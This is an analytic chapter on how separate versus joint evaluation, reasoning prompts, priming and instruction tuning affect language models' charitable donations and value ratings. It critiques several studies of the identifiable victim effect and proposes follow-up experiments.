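In *separate evaluation*, the judge considers each case alone, as when a model reads one appeal and states how much to donate. In *joint evaluation*, the judge considers two or more cases together, as when a model chooses between two rescues and is given the size of both groups. People sometimes favour one cause when they judge the two separately and the other when they compare them. Comparison also changes language models' answers, though not always in the direction researchers expect.

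### Why a number means little on its own

In 1996, the psychologist Christopher Hsee explained such reversals with the idea of *evaluability*, which is how easily someone can tell whether a feature is good or bad without a comparison. An appeal might say that $40,000 will vaccinate 900 children. Most readers can't tell whether 900 is a lot for that money, so the number has little effect on how much they give. A photograph of a sick child affects them without any comparison. If a second appeal offers to vaccinate 300 children for the same price, readers can see that 900 is good value, and the photograph matters relatively less.

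On the evaluability account, donors who ignore a number may care about it but have no way to judge it. An aid worker who knows what vaccination usually costs could judge the number without seeing a second appeal. If this account is right, a benchmark such as "similar programmes reach 300 children" should help an ordinary donor much as a second appeal would.

Kogut and Ritov describe another explanation, that feelings dominate when people judge cases separately and other considerations come in when they compare them. They cite a 1994 study in which people would pay more to save dolphins than to prevent skin cancer in farm workers when each cause was presented alone, but put the farm workers first when they saw both together. Dolphins presumably aroused stronger feelings, and someone asked only about dolphins isn't prompted to consider whether people matter more than animals.

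Appeals that differ only in number could help separate the two explanations. Without a photograph or a story, such appeals arouse little feeling that a comparison could weaken. If people still respond more to the number when they see both appeals, evaluability is the better explanation.

### One child or eight for the same price

In the first experiment of their paper on separate and joint evaluation, Kogut and Ritov asked 153 students who had just earned 20 shekels each to donate real money. Each student read about either one sick child or eight, and treatment would cost 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000) in both cases. When the children were identified by name, age and picture, students gave an average of 10.7 shekels to the single child and 5.0 to the group of eight.

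Giving less to the group is hard to justify, because the same sum would save eight lives instead of one. But each student saw only one appeal and had no reason to think about the other. The single child may also have seemed more dependent on donors, because eight families could share the cost.

In the second experiment, people who had to choose between helping the child and helping the group preferred the group. Small and colleagues report that people who could give to either cause or both gave similar amounts to each. When people saw both causes together, fewer gave anything, and the average gift was lower than when people saw only one. These results are compatible if many people want to help both causes but, when they can help only one, choose the group because it has more people.

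The preference for a single child in separate evaluation is the less certain part of this reversal. In Majumder and colleagues' large replication of the companion study, people pledged almost the same to one identified child as to eight. If people who see only one appeal value the child and the group equally, comparison creates a preference for the group rather than reversing a preference for the child. That would still fit evaluability, which predicts only that the number of children counts for more when people compare appeals.

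The letter that combined Rokia's story with famine statistics asked only for a gift to Rokia, unlike a joint evaluation that offers a choice between two causes. Readers who decided that the famine mattered more could not give to it instead, so the smaller gifts don't show that anyone came to prefer the statistical victims. Small and colleagues expected the statistics to remind readers of the many people who would go without help.

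### Three ways to show cases to a model

People can't forget the first letter before reading the second, so experiments on separate evaluation usually give each letter to a different group. A language model starts a new conversation with no record of the previous one, unless the software supplies it. The same model can therefore judge both letters separately, and any inconsistency is between two answers from one model rather than between two groups of people.

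An experimenter can arrange the cases in three ways:

- **Fresh conversations.** The model sees one case and nothing else. This is separate evaluation.
- **Earlier answers in view.** The model judges the cases in turn, and each new prompt includes its previous answers. The first judgment is still separate, and later ones may depend on it.
- **All cases in one prompt.** The model reads every case before it answers. This is joint evaluation.

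A model that rates two famines side by side can give both the highest rating, so joint evaluation does not require a trade-off. A forced choice or a shared budget adds one, because helping one group then leaves less for the other.

### Ratings of money, alone and together

Joseph Marks and Marius Vollberg compared all three arrangements in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (October 2026). On the −50 to +50 scale described earlier, the models rated winning and losing each of 20 amounts, from £0.20 to £12, in an imagined lottery. For each model and arrangement, the researchers ran 30 simulated participants, meaning sets of runs that differ in details such as the order of the amounts.

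The low exponents reported earlier, from 0.01 to 0.37, came from nine instruction-tuned models in fresh conversations. The base model Llama 3.1 405B had an exponent of about 0.07 in an earlier test with slightly different wording, so later training is probably not the only cause of the flat ratings.

Two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 nano, also rated the amounts under two other conditions, one with their earlier ratings visible and one with all the amounts shown together. Both then repeated the exercise with percentage changes in a stock's price. The table gives their exponents for gains first, then for losses.

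| Task and model | Alone | Earlier ratings in view | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling, Kimi K2.5 | 0.20, 0.17 | 0.56, 0.53 | 0.96, 0.87 |
| Gambling, GPT-5 nano | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.34, 0.45 | 0.98, 0.98 |
| Stocks, Kimi K2.5 | 0.30, 0.43 | 0.66, 0.68 | 0.99, 0.98 |
| Stocks, GPT-5 nano | 0.26, 0.30 | 0.52, 0.57 | 0.99, 0.99 |

Kimi's ratings of gambling wins show how large the change is. The curve fitted to its ratings of amounts alone gives about 13 points for winning £0.20 and 30 for winning £12. The curve for amounts rated together gives about 1 and 50. Multiplying the win by 60 therefore multiplies the rating by about 2.3 when Kimi rates amounts alone and by about 50 when it rates them together.

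The joint prompt also changed the answer format, because the model returned all its ratings in one numbered list. A list might encourage a model to spread its answers over the scale even if it does not think differently about the amounts. Marks and Vollberg therefore rely more on the condition in which the model rated one amount at a time with its earlier ratings in view. The exponents in that condition were well above those from fresh conversations, which suggests that comparison has an effect even without the list format.

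With that arrangement, the curves also varied a lot between runs. Some were almost straight, while others jumped to a high rating and stayed there. Perhaps in some runs the model rated a small early amount highly and then had little room left to rate larger ones higher. A curve that rises and then flattens was the best fit for 7 of Kimi's 30 gambling runs and 9 of GPT-5 nano's.

A model could get an exponent near 1 through simple arithmetic, without considering how each outcome would feel. Kimi's joint ratings are roughly what it would get by rating £12 at the top of the scale and the other amounts in proportion. The quality checks flagged a non-negligible number of GPT-5 nano's joint gambling ratings, and one of those checks looks for ratings that repeat the amount, such as 5 for winning £5. Removing the flagged ratings didn't change the study's conclusions, but that check would miss a model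 that simply doubled every amount.

Proportional ratings aren't necessarily more accurate, either. Winning £12 doesn't have to feel 60 times as good as winning 20 pence, and for most people it probably doesn't. But saving 60 lives may well be 60 times as important as saving one, whatever it feels like.

Judging cases side by side also changed whether gains or losses drew the stronger reaction. When Kimi rates cases one at a time, its fitted curve gives winning £1 a rating of 18.4 and losing £1 a rating of −15.3. When it rates them side by side, the ratings are 4.6 and −5.9, so the loss draws the stronger reaction. GPT-5 nano's stronger reaction to gains disappeared when it rated cases side by side, but did not reverse.

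Separate ratings were a poor guide to what the models chose. With an exponent of 0.2, a 50 percent chance of winning £12 is worth the same as £12 × 0.5^(1/0.2), or about 38 pence for certain. A model that followed such ratings would take a guaranteed £1 over this gamble, which is worth £6 on average. But Kimi and four other models took the gamble at least 94 percent of the time when it was worth more on average than the sure amount. The remaining four models followed the averages less closely. Marks and Vollberg caution that this mismatch doesn't prove that a model has one set of values for feelings and another for choices, because only the choices involve a comparison.

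These results are all about money, and Marks and Vollberg did not test lives. The informal experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo and absent employees hints that something similar can happen with people, since the model responded to the number affected only when it answered every version in one conversation.

The largest amount of money was only 60 times the smallest, so proportional ratings fit on a 50-point scale. They would fit poorly in a test with victims, whose numbers can vary much more. If three million starving children rate 50, a proportional rating for 100,000 children is 1.7 and for 1,000 children is 0.02. A model that rated a thousand starving children well above zero would look insensitive to scope, although it might only be interpreting the scale's end labels sensibly. Budgets without an upper limit would be a better measure.

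### Rokia and the general fund

In Raiyan's fourth experiment (3,903 usable replies), some prompts presented only a named child, some only the famine statistics, and some both. In separate evaluation, the average gift was $2.94 to the child and $2.78 to the famine victims, a gap of 16 cents (d = 0.14). The gap was 33 cents at temperature 0 and 10 cents at 0.7.

In the joint condition, the models also divided $5 between Rokia, a general fund and themselves. Most favoured Rokia, and on average the models gave her $2.47, gave the fund $1.28 and kept $1.31.

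Raiyan nevertheless concludes that comparison weakens the identifiable victim effect, and recommends joint evaluation to reduce bias. The conclusion rests on the average gift of $2.85 in the combined condition, which lies between the two separate averages. The difference between $2.85 and the $2.94 average for the child alone gives a d of 0.07, half the original 0.14. But that calculation compares gifts after reading about the child alone with gifts after reading about both, so it doesn't compare the child with the famine victims.

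It isn't clear what the $2.85 measures. According to the methods section, the main measure in the joint condition is the amount given to the identified child, but Rokia received $2.47. It can't be the total donated either, which was about $3.70. Most likely, the models answered the usual donation question after reading both descriptions and divided the $5 in a separate task. In that case, $2.85 is comparable to the average gift after the letter that combined Rokia's story with famine statistics, where readers had no second cause to choose. An average gift midway between those for each description read alone might mean only that one description was more moving than the other and the model responded to both.

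The three amounts in the split add up to $5.06, which Raiyan attributes to rounding. But rounding three averages to the nearest cent can add at most 1.5 cents, so either some replies must have broken the instruction to allocate exactly $5, or the averages must cover different sets of replies.

The split itself is evidence against Raiyan's conclusion. Rokia received $1.19 more than the fund, more than seven times the gap in separate evaluation, so comparison appears to have made the preference for the named child much stronger.

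That conclusion would also be premature, because dividing one budget is different from making two separate gifts. Suppose a donor thinks a dollar does slightly more good for Rokia than for the famine victims. With a separate $5 available for each gift, the donor might give Rokia $3.00 and the victims $2.90. With a single $5 to divide, the same donor has a reason to give Rokia all of it, since each dollar does slightly more good there. The gap could grow from 10 cents to $5 without any change in the donor's opinion. Another donor might strongly prefer Rokia but divide the money evenly because an even split looks fair.

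The wording of the joint prompt, which offers a choice between helping "Rokia specifically" and "a general fund addressing the broader food crisis affecting millions", could also have favoured Rokia. The second option is a fund rather than a group of children, so a model might hesitate over how the money would be spent. Rokia also comes first in both the question and the answer form, and the published prompt has no version with the order reversed.

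Total giving also rose. The models donated about 75 cents more when they divided the budget than when they read about the child alone, while people in Kogut and Ritov's research gave less when they saw both causes. Models may tend to give something to every recipient listed, which would raise the total whenever a prompt adds one.

A fair test of comparison would keep the budgets from separate evaluation. The joint prompt could describe both causes and provide $5 for each, with no transfers between them. The only change would then be the added description of the other cause. If the 16-cent gap shrank, comparison would have weakened the effect. A second test could use a shared budget, replace the fund with "other hungry children", and put each recipient first in half of the prompts.

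### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

A model's choice between two options in one session can also conflict with the prices it puts on them in separate sessions. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found this kind of reversal in people in the early 1970s. For example, one gamble might offer an 80 percent chance of $10 and another a 20 percent chance of $40, both worth $8 on average. People often choose the first but ask a higher price to sell the second.

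An informal but preregistered experiment in 2026 found the same pattern in Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.5. It used 28 pairs of gambles and 25,920 calls. For each pair, a model chose between the gambles in one session and gave a selling price for each in two others. The choice and the prices disagreed 48.4 percent of the time at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7 percent at the highest.

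The models' choices and prices disagreed mostly in one direction, whereas random answers would disagree equally often in both. Chance could otherwise explain the first figure, because random answers would disagree half the time. At the lowest settings, models chose the likelier prize but priced the larger one higher in 38.9 percent of comparisons, and did the opposite in 9.5 percent. At the highest settings, the figures were 25.4 and 5.3 percent. The models were also rarely inconsistent about pairs in which one gamble was plainly better, so they were able to compare gambles.

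This inconsistency could cost a model money. Suppose it prefers a gamble with a likelier prize to one with a larger prize, but values the first at $7 and the second at $9, and will buy or sell at those prices. A trader could sell it the second gamble for $9, exchange that for the first, and then buy the first back for $7, leaving the model $2 poorer and with neither gamble.

The experiment doesn't prove that comparison alone causes the reversal, because the type of answer changes too. Pricing a gamble requires an answer in dollars, which may draw attention to the size of the prize. Asking for both prices in one prompt would help separate these two explanations. If the reversal disappeared, seeing the other gamble would be the likely cause, but if it remained, the request for a price would be a better explanation.

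For victims, the equivalent test would have a model choose which of two appeals to fund and, in separate sessions, recommend a donation for each appeal on its own. A model might choose a clinic for 1,000 patients over surgery for one named child, yet recommend a larger donation for the surgery when it sees the appeals separately. An evaluation with only one of these questions would not reveal the conflict.

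### Which answers show what a model values

The argument for joint evaluation is that a model's ratings can't show how it values the number of victims if it is unclear how to use the scale. A model that rates one starving child 5 out of 5 in a fresh conversation can rate the child 2 and a famine 5 when it is given both cases together. People may also prefer their joint judgments on reflection. A student who gave money to save one child might want to change the gift after learning that the same money would save eight.

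Joint evaluation can also suggest the answer. If a prompt lists 10, 100 and 1,000 hungry children and keeps every other detail the same, the number is obviously supposed to matter. A model could respond with budgets that increase with the number of children, yet ignore the number when it sees only one appeal. Separate evaluation doesn't give this hint, so it is a better test of how much weight the model gives to numbers on its own.

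Marks and Vollberg suggest that models construct their valuations when asked instead of retrieving fixed ones. If so, there may be no single value to uncover, but some answers can still be more informative than others. A model's joint budgets for feeding children reflect something general about the model if they also predict which programmes it chooses and how it divides a shared budget, but are mostly a product of the format if they predict nothing outside that one prompt.

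The best test of whether to rely on a model presents cases the same way they will appear in actual use. A donor who pastes in one letter and asks how much to give is using separate evaluation, while a donor who asks which of three charities to support is using joint evaluation. In a long conversation about several appeals, earlier answers stay in the model's context, so the first appeal could influence the advice on all the others.

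Automated grant scoring can combine the weaknesses of these arrangements. A program might send each application to a model in a fresh conversation, collect scores out of ten, and fund the applications with the highest scores. An application to feed 50 children, with a moving story about one of them, might score 9, while a drier one to feed 5,000 children at the same cost scores 8. The program would then choose the first over the second by comparing their scores, without ever asking the model to compare the applications.

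Putting 200 applications in one prompt would be unwieldy, and comparing every possible pair would take 19,900 prompts. The program could use fewer prompts by including the same few scored reference cases in each one, such as projects that help 10, 1,000 and 100,000 people, so that the model has something to judge each number against. It could also compare applications directly when their scores are close, once in each order, and send a pair to a person if the comparison contradicts the scores.

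## What reasoning, priming and training do to the effect

Three of Raiyan's other experiments show the model one appeal at a time, rather than two together, and add an instruction to reason, a lesson about the bias, or a short exercise to the prompt. If an addition widens or closes the gap between the named child and the famine victims, that is a clue to what causes the gap. Comparing a model before and after part of its training gives another clue.

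### Four ways of asking

A *chain-of-thought prompt* tells a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The reasoning experiment (8,238 usable replies) compares the ordinary prompt with three versions that tell the model to think step by step. The "standard" version represents ordinary reasoning. The "empathetic" version tells the model to consider the victims' feelings and suffering, and how a donation would change their lives. The "utilitarian" version tells it to consider lives saved per dollar, cost-effectiveness and total welfare.

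| Instruction | Named child | Famine victims | Difference | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | +$0.17 | 0.15 |
| Standard | $3.26 | $2.84 | +$0.42 | 0.41 |
| Empathetic | $3.51 | $3.22 | +$0.29 | 0.28 |
| Utilitarian | $3.15 | $3.23 | −$0.08 | −0.05 |

Raiyan concludes that standard reasoning nearly triples the effect and that only utilitarian reasoning removes it. Doing sums apparently lowered people's gifts to Rokia, and Raiyan expected reasoning to do the same in models, but none of the instructions lowered gifts to the child. Even the utilitarian instruction raised them by 15 cents, and it closed the gap by raising gifts to the famine victims by 40 cents.

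The standard instruction is less neutral than its name suggests, because it asks the model to consider the impact of its donation, "how many people could be helped, and the most effective use of charitable dollars". The utilitarian instruction asks for much the same considerations, yet the gaps under the two instructions differ by 50 cents. This overlap makes it hard to describe the reasoning under one as emotional and under the other as rational.

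The standard instruction may favour the child for a simpler reason. Only Rokia's appeal describes what a gift would do, so a model reasoning about the impact of its donation will find a benefit described there but not in the famine figures.

The tripling is also less certain than 8,238 replies make it seem. Each average covers about 80 model-story pairs, with up to 13 replies per pair. If the replies within a pair are nearly identical, as they seem to be in the basic experiment, a change in the gap has a standard error of roughly 18 cents, and the 25-cent increase under standard reasoning could easily be chance. The 50-cent difference between standard and utilitarian reasoning is harder to attribute to chance, though it is the largest of six possible comparisons. The true error may be smaller because the same stories appear under every instruction.

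Raiyan's p-value for the differences between instructions is below 10⁻¹⁵, but it was calculated as if every reply were independent. The test also seems to cover only about 7,200 of the replies, and the paper doesn't explain what happened to the other thousand.

The measured effect of standard reasoning also depends on the baseline. With no added instruction, the gap was 17 cents in this experiment but 36 cents in the teaching experiment. Compared with the 36-cent baseline, standard reasoning adds only six cents.

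Llama 3 70B Instruct showed the largest effect, with a d of 6.37 under standard reasoning. It gave every child $5, so almost all the variation is in its gifts to the famine victims. Giving them $4 in 62 of 65 replies and $5 in the other three would produce a d of about 6.4 from a gap of only 95 cents, slightly less than the model's gap in the basic experiment. Raiyan first attributes the figure to the $5 ceiling, but later cites it as evidence that reasoning amplifies the effect in models trained to be helpful. GPT-OSS-20B gave more to the famine victims (d = −1.10), and Granite showed no gap.

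### Reasoning that comes after the gift

The model is told to think before answering, but the answer form puts the donation first and the explanation last. If the model follows the form, its written reasoning comes too late to affect the donation.

Raiyan's explanation of the tripling depends on reasoning that a reply in the required format could not contain. Raiyan proposes that each sentence of reasoning reinforces the emotion of the one before, until the model gives more. Some models do reason in separate text before their visible reply, and others may have ignored the format and explained themselves first. Raiyan did not analyse any of this reasoning, and acknowledges that the explanation still needs to be checked against it.

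A simple test would keep the instruction and vary the explanation, placing it before the gift in some prompts, after it in others, and omitting it from the rest. If the gap is the same in all three, the words of the instruction are enough to produce it, and the instruction would be working as a hint about what matters.

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models 100 moral scenarios, three times each with built-in reasoning on and three times each with it off. Turning reasoning on changed the majority verdict in 1 percent of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6 percent for GPT-5.5, 8 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9 percent for Qwen3.5. Some of these changes are probably noise, because verdicts also varied between runs of the same setting in up to seven scenarios.

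The models changed the ethical theory they cited in 9 to 19 percent of scenarios, more often than they changed their decisions. A model's explanation can therefore change while its decision stays the same, which is another reason not to infer the cause of a gift from the explanation the model gives for it.

The amount of reasoning also varied widely among Madur's five models. Claude used an average of 33 tokens (words or parts of words) to reason and Qwen3.5 used 2,639, so Claude's stability may only show that it hardly reasoned. Gemini's "instant" setting still allowed a little reasoning.

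When the models reasoned, they agreed with one another more often on the 21 scenarios where they had disagreed without reasoning. But Madur selected those scenarios because the models had disagreed on them, so some improvement was likely on any second attempt, and agreement over all 100 scenarios barely changed. The result closest to the identifiable victim effect comes from ten sets of three scenarios that differed only in a person's nationality, age or similar details. DeepSeek's verdict depended on such details in three sets without reasoning and in one set with it. This hints that reasoning can make a model less sensitive to who the person is, but the difference is only two sets.

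Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, also found only marginal differences when they turned reasoning on. But in one test in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, being a victim raised a person's moral rating by 0.8 points in ChatGPT 5 Thinking and not at all in ChatGPT 5 Instant. These are separate versions of the product, so they may differ in more than how long they reason.

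None of these studies measures donations, and a yes-or-no verdict can stay the same even when the amount a model would give changes by 25 cents. Still, they give little reason to expect reasoning to amplify bias in general. What a model is prompted to reason about seems to matter more than whether it reasons.

### A lesson about the bias

In the teaching experiment (3,798 replies), some prompts began with the lesson that Small and colleagues gave their participants. With the lesson, the models still gave the named child about $2.98 but gave statistical victims 18 cents less, so the gap grew from 36 cents to 54.

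The lesson reduced total giving in both people and models. In people, it halved gifts to Rokia and left gifts to the famine victims about the same, whereas in the models it mainly reduced gifts to the famine victims. Raiyan nonetheless describes the model result as a close replication of the human one.

It isn't clear that the lesson made the models' preference stronger. An 18-cent change in the gap is only about one standard error, calculated as above. Raiyan's third experiment used almost the same lesson. Its d of 0.35 implies a gap of about 37 cents, nearly the same as the gap without a lesson here. It is safer to conclude that the lesson failed to reduce the preference.

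The failure doesn't seem to come from ignorance of the effect, since models identified and defined it correctly 94.5 percent of the time when Raiyan asked them directly. (The paper calls this 94.5 percent of models, but 15 of 16 models would be 93.75 percent, so it is presumably a share of replies.) As with the instruction to be consistent, one possible reason for the failure is that the model saw only one appeal at a time.

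Raiyan identifies GPT-OSS-20B as the only model in which the lesson corrected the bias. After the lesson, it gave the child less (d = 0.59) without giving the famine victims less. But it showed no reliable preference for the child in the basic experiment, so there may have been no bias to correct.

### Sums and feelings

In the priming experiment (3,701 replies), one of two exercises comes before the appeal. One is a set of five arithmetic problems. The other is to describe, in one word each, feelings about a baby, a sunset, home, a newborn kitten and a reunion with a loved one.

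Here the models did move in the same direction as people. They gave the child $2.84 after the sums and $3.35 after the questions about feelings, while gifts to the famine victims rose by only about 10 cents. The published figures imply that the gap between the two gifts was about 8 cents after the sums and 49 cents after the questions about feelings. That change in the gap is a little over two standard errors.

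Emotion is one explanation, but the feelings exercise also resembles the child's story in content. The exercise mentions a baby and a loved one, whereas the famine letter mentions maize production. A model could give the child more because the exercise brought children and affection into the prompt, without anything like a change of mood. An exercise about anger or music would test this, as would arithmetic problems about babies.

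The experiment also has no prompts without an exercise, so it can't show whether the sums exercise reduced the gap or the feelings exercise increased it. In the experiments with untreated prompts, the gap ranges from 16 to 36 cents, which is consistent with both explanations.

### The list of remedies

Raiyan ends with a summary of how much each remedy changes d from its baseline. Several entries don't match the experiments behind them.

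| Remedy | Change in d, according to the summary | Result of the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian reasoning | 0.15 to −0.05 | The gap goes from 17 cents to −8 cents |
| Arithmetic exercise | 0.51 to 0.08 | There is no untreated baseline, and 0.51 appears to be the effect after the feelings exercise |
| Lesson about the bias | 0.35 to 0.19 | The gap widens from 36 cents to 54 |
| Joint evaluation | 0.14 to 0.07 | The second figure doesn't compare the child with the famine victims |
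| Empathetic reasoning | 0.15 to 0.28 | The gap widens from 17 cents to 29 |

The entry for the lesson has the wrong sign. After the lesson, d was probably about 0.55. The 0.19 in the summary matches the size of the drop in gifts to statistical victims, so it may have ended up in the wrong place. The summary also leaves out standard reasoning, which had the largest unwanted effect.

Utilitarian reasoning is the best supported of the remedies, and Raiyan recommends building it into the instructions for any model that allocates aid. Raiyan suggests wording about impact per dollar, the number of beneficiaries and cost-effectiveness, but didn't test it. The wording overlaps with both the standard and the utilitarian instructions, which moved the gap in opposite directions, so an aid organisation should test it before relying on it.

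*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a study of economic biases, found a similar contrast between telling a model how to decide and giving it more information. Telling models to think of themselves as rational investors who maximise expected utility made their answers modestly more rational, but combining that instruction with further useful information did not make them more rational. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

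### Adding emotion to a moral question

If emotional language drives the effect, adding it to other moral questions should change the answers. Sauter and Schirmer tested this with dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule to prevent harm. Some versions added vivid suffering, such as terrified screams, some spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, and some replaced a stranger with a family member. The options and the number of people involved stayed the same.

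Across 22 models, most of the changes made the rule-breaking choice 5 to 15 percentage points more likely. On average, spelling out the benefit had the largest effect, followed by vivid suffering. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was an exception and responded most to suffering and family ties. In a small survey of 132 people, vivid suffering had a larger effect (10.5 points) than stated benefits (8.3). If models respond this strongly to stated benefits, the promise that a gift will change Rokia's life could affect their choices more than her name or her hunger.

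*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026) added emotions to first-person descriptions of actions, as in "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy". Seven models rated how acceptable the actions were on a scale from 1 to 7. Positive emotions raised the ratings of Qwen3-8B, the most sensitive model, by an average of 1.21 points, and negative ones lowered them by 1.15. Ratings from GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash changed much less. Human raters showed no such pattern.

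However, an emotion can reveal something about the person who has it. Remorse raised the models' ratings even though it is unpleasant, and relief lowered them. Someone who regrets an action may well deserve a kinder judgment than someone who is relieved by it, so the models were probably responding to character at least some of the time, rather than to the mood of the text.

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, avoided this problem by putting an unrelated passage first, such as one about a pleasant picnic or a foul smell. Even in easy cases, unpleasant passages lowered the rate at which Llama 3.2 3B followed a moral rule by more than 30 percentage points, but neutral and pleasant passages lowered it too. Compared with neutral passages, unpleasant ones lowered the rate by at most a little over 10 points in any model, so most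 of Llama's drop came from having an extra passage of any kind. The passages had little effect when GPT-4.1 judged other people's behaviour.

The priming experiment has no neutral exercise to separate the effect of feelings from the effect of added text. Another reason for caution is that the most sensitive models are small, while most of the models in Raiyan's pool are much larger.

### Before and after instruction tuning

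Raiyan argues that training on human feedback amplifies the identifiable victim effect. In this training, people compare a model's replies, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. If they prefer warm, sympathetic replies, the model might learn to respond strongly to a suffering child.

The main evidence is a comparison of two versions of Llama 3 70B. The base model has a d of 0.47, and the instruction-tuned model has a d of 1.38. In dollars the difference nearly disappears:

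| Llama 3 70B | Named child | Famine victims | Difference | Implied standard deviation | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | $3.11 | $2.25 | $0.86 | $1.83 | 0.47 |
| Instruction-tuned | $5.00 | $4.01 | $0.99 | $0.72 | 1.38 |

The gap grew by 13 cents with tuning. If the tuned model's answers had varied as much as the base model's, its d would have been about 0.54. At a temperature of 0.7, where both versions have the most replies, the gaps were 75 and 80 cents. Tuning mainly made the model give more to everyone and answer more consistently, though the $5 ceiling may hide a larger preference.

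The smaller pair, the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, doesn't show how training changes the effect, because the tuned version always gave $5. The base version gave few usable replies, and they favoured the famine victims by $1.60 in the main results but the child by 75 cents in the separate results for temperature 0.

Even a large difference within one pair wouldn't isolate the effect of human feedback, because instruction tuning also includes training on example answers, which teaches the model the question-and-answer format. Raiyan acknowledges in a footnote that the two versions can differ in their training data and objectives, and calls the comparison suggestive, but writes in the results section that it confirms a systematic amplification.

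Raiyan also compares GPT-OSS-120B (d = 1.55) with GPT-OSS-20B (d = −0.19) and suggests that the larger model has absorbed the training more deeply. But both models are instruction-tuned, so they differ in size but had roughly the same type of training. If similar training produces a strong preference in one model and none in the other, training can't be the whole explanation. The larger model's preference also changes direction with temperature.

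Sauter and Schirmer's results also fit poorly with a general amplification. Newer Llama and DeepSeek models responded more to added context than older ones, while newer OpenAI and Anthropic models responded less. All 22 models they tested were instruction-tuned.

Bini and colleagues offer some indirect support for Raiyan. On questions about preferences, such as choices between gambles, larger and newer models gave more human-like answers. Claude 2 matched the typical human bias on one of six questions and Claude 3 Opus on four. Bini and colleagues conjecture that human feedback is partly responsible but do not test this. On questions about probabilities and evidence, the more advanced models became more rational, so feedback would have to make models more human-like on preference questions but not on these.

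The best evidence that tuning can increase a moral bias concerns a different bias, the *Knobe effect*, in which people are more likely to call a side effect intentional if it is harmful than if it is helpful, even when the person responsible didn't care about it either way. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) compared base and tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma models on 80 scenarios and found a larger effect after tuning in all three. However, part of the increase could come from the models learning to answer the question, since a base model that doesn't understand the task would also show little difference between harmful and helpful cases.

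Raimondi and colleagues then ran the tuned model but replaced the numbers it computed at one layer, or stage of processing, with those from the base model. At the right layer, this removed the effect, which shows that the later tuned layers don't create the bias on their own. The bias may not be located in that one layer, though, because each layer builds on the previous ones, so the replacement discards everything the tuned model computed up to that point.

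*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reaches a different conclusion about cognitive biases in general. It scores each model on a set of biases, compares which models have similar scores, and finds that pretraining (learning to continue text, before any tuning) is the primary cause. The two results are compatible if pretraining supplies a bias and tuning brings it out. Marks and Vollberg also obtained nearly flat ratings of money from a base model, which suggests that insensitivity to size can arise before tuning.

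### Three possible sources

One possible source of the effect is charity appeals in the training text. Fundraisers have used stories about single children for decades, and a model trained on such text may learn that generosity follows these stories. The base Llama prefers the child, as this explanation predicts, but this is weak evidence because five stories could produce a gap that size by chance. The explanation also doesn't account for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek R1, unless later training overrode what they learned from the appeals.

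The second possible explanation is raters' taste for warmth. It explains tuned models' generosity better than it explains whom they favour. Tuning raised Llama's gifts to the child by $1.89 and to the famine victims by $1.76, and a rater who likes compassion may reward it in both cases. No one seems to have measured whether raters prefer responses that show more sympathy for a named child than for famine victims.

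The third is an internal response to emotional content. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such responses in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, and recorded its internal values as it processed the stories. For each emotion, they averaged these values and subtracted the average across all emotions to get an *emotion vector*, a pattern used to measure how strongly the model represents that emotion in other text.

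The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. Changing only the number of milligrams in a sentence about taking a painkiller, from a safe dose to a dangerous one, changed their response. The number of victims could affect them similarly, and it would be useful to test whether the response keeps growing from ten hungry children to three million.

Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether the vectors affect choices. The model chose between pairs of 64 activities, such as formatting data or being trusted with something important. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by an average of 212 points, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the standard Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen half the time would then be chosen about 77 percent of the time with the "blissful" vector and 15 percent with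 the "hostile" one. The researchers stress that this doesn't mean the model feels anything.

An emotion vector would be compatible with the other two explanations, since charity appeals and raters could both act through it. According to Sofroniew and colleagues, a model learns to represent emotions during pretraining because this helps it predict what people will write, and later training can shape how its assistant character uses those representations. Their experiments involve no donations or victims, so they show that a mechanism exists but not that Rokia's story works through it.

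The promise in Rokia's appeal could also produce the gap without any bias. Researchers should check this first by giving both appeals the same promise, because that test requires only new prompts.

### An experiment to separate them

If the gap survives, researchers could try to create it through training. They would take two copies of one base model and continue training one on charity appeals about named individuals and the other on appeals that describe the same needs with statistics. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) is a small-scale precedent, which trains Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on 1,000 controlled pairs of texts about compassion for animals.

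Both copies would first learn to follow instructions from the same examples. Each would then have three versions: one without preference training, one trained on the choices of raters who prefer warm replies, and one trained on the choices of raters who prefer plain ones. The preference examples should not mention charity or victims, because they could teach the effect directly. Training each of the six versions with three random seeds would produce 18 models.

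| If the effect comes from | The gap should be larger |
|---|---|
| Charity appeals | After appeals about named individuals, whatever the raters prefer |
| Raters' taste for warmth | After training on warm replies, whichever appeals the model read |
| The two in combination | Only after both named appeals and training on warm replies |

The test itself should use many matched pairs of stories, allow gifts above $5 and report the gap in dollars.

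As a second step, researchers could remove the emotion vectors for distress and compassion while the models with the largest gaps read each appeal. If the effect depends on these vectors, removing them should shrink the gap more than removing random vectors of the same size. Sauter and Schirmer have used similar changes to models' internal activations to raise and lower their sensitivity to context. The researchers would also have to check that the altered model still understood the appeal, for example by asking it how many people needed help.

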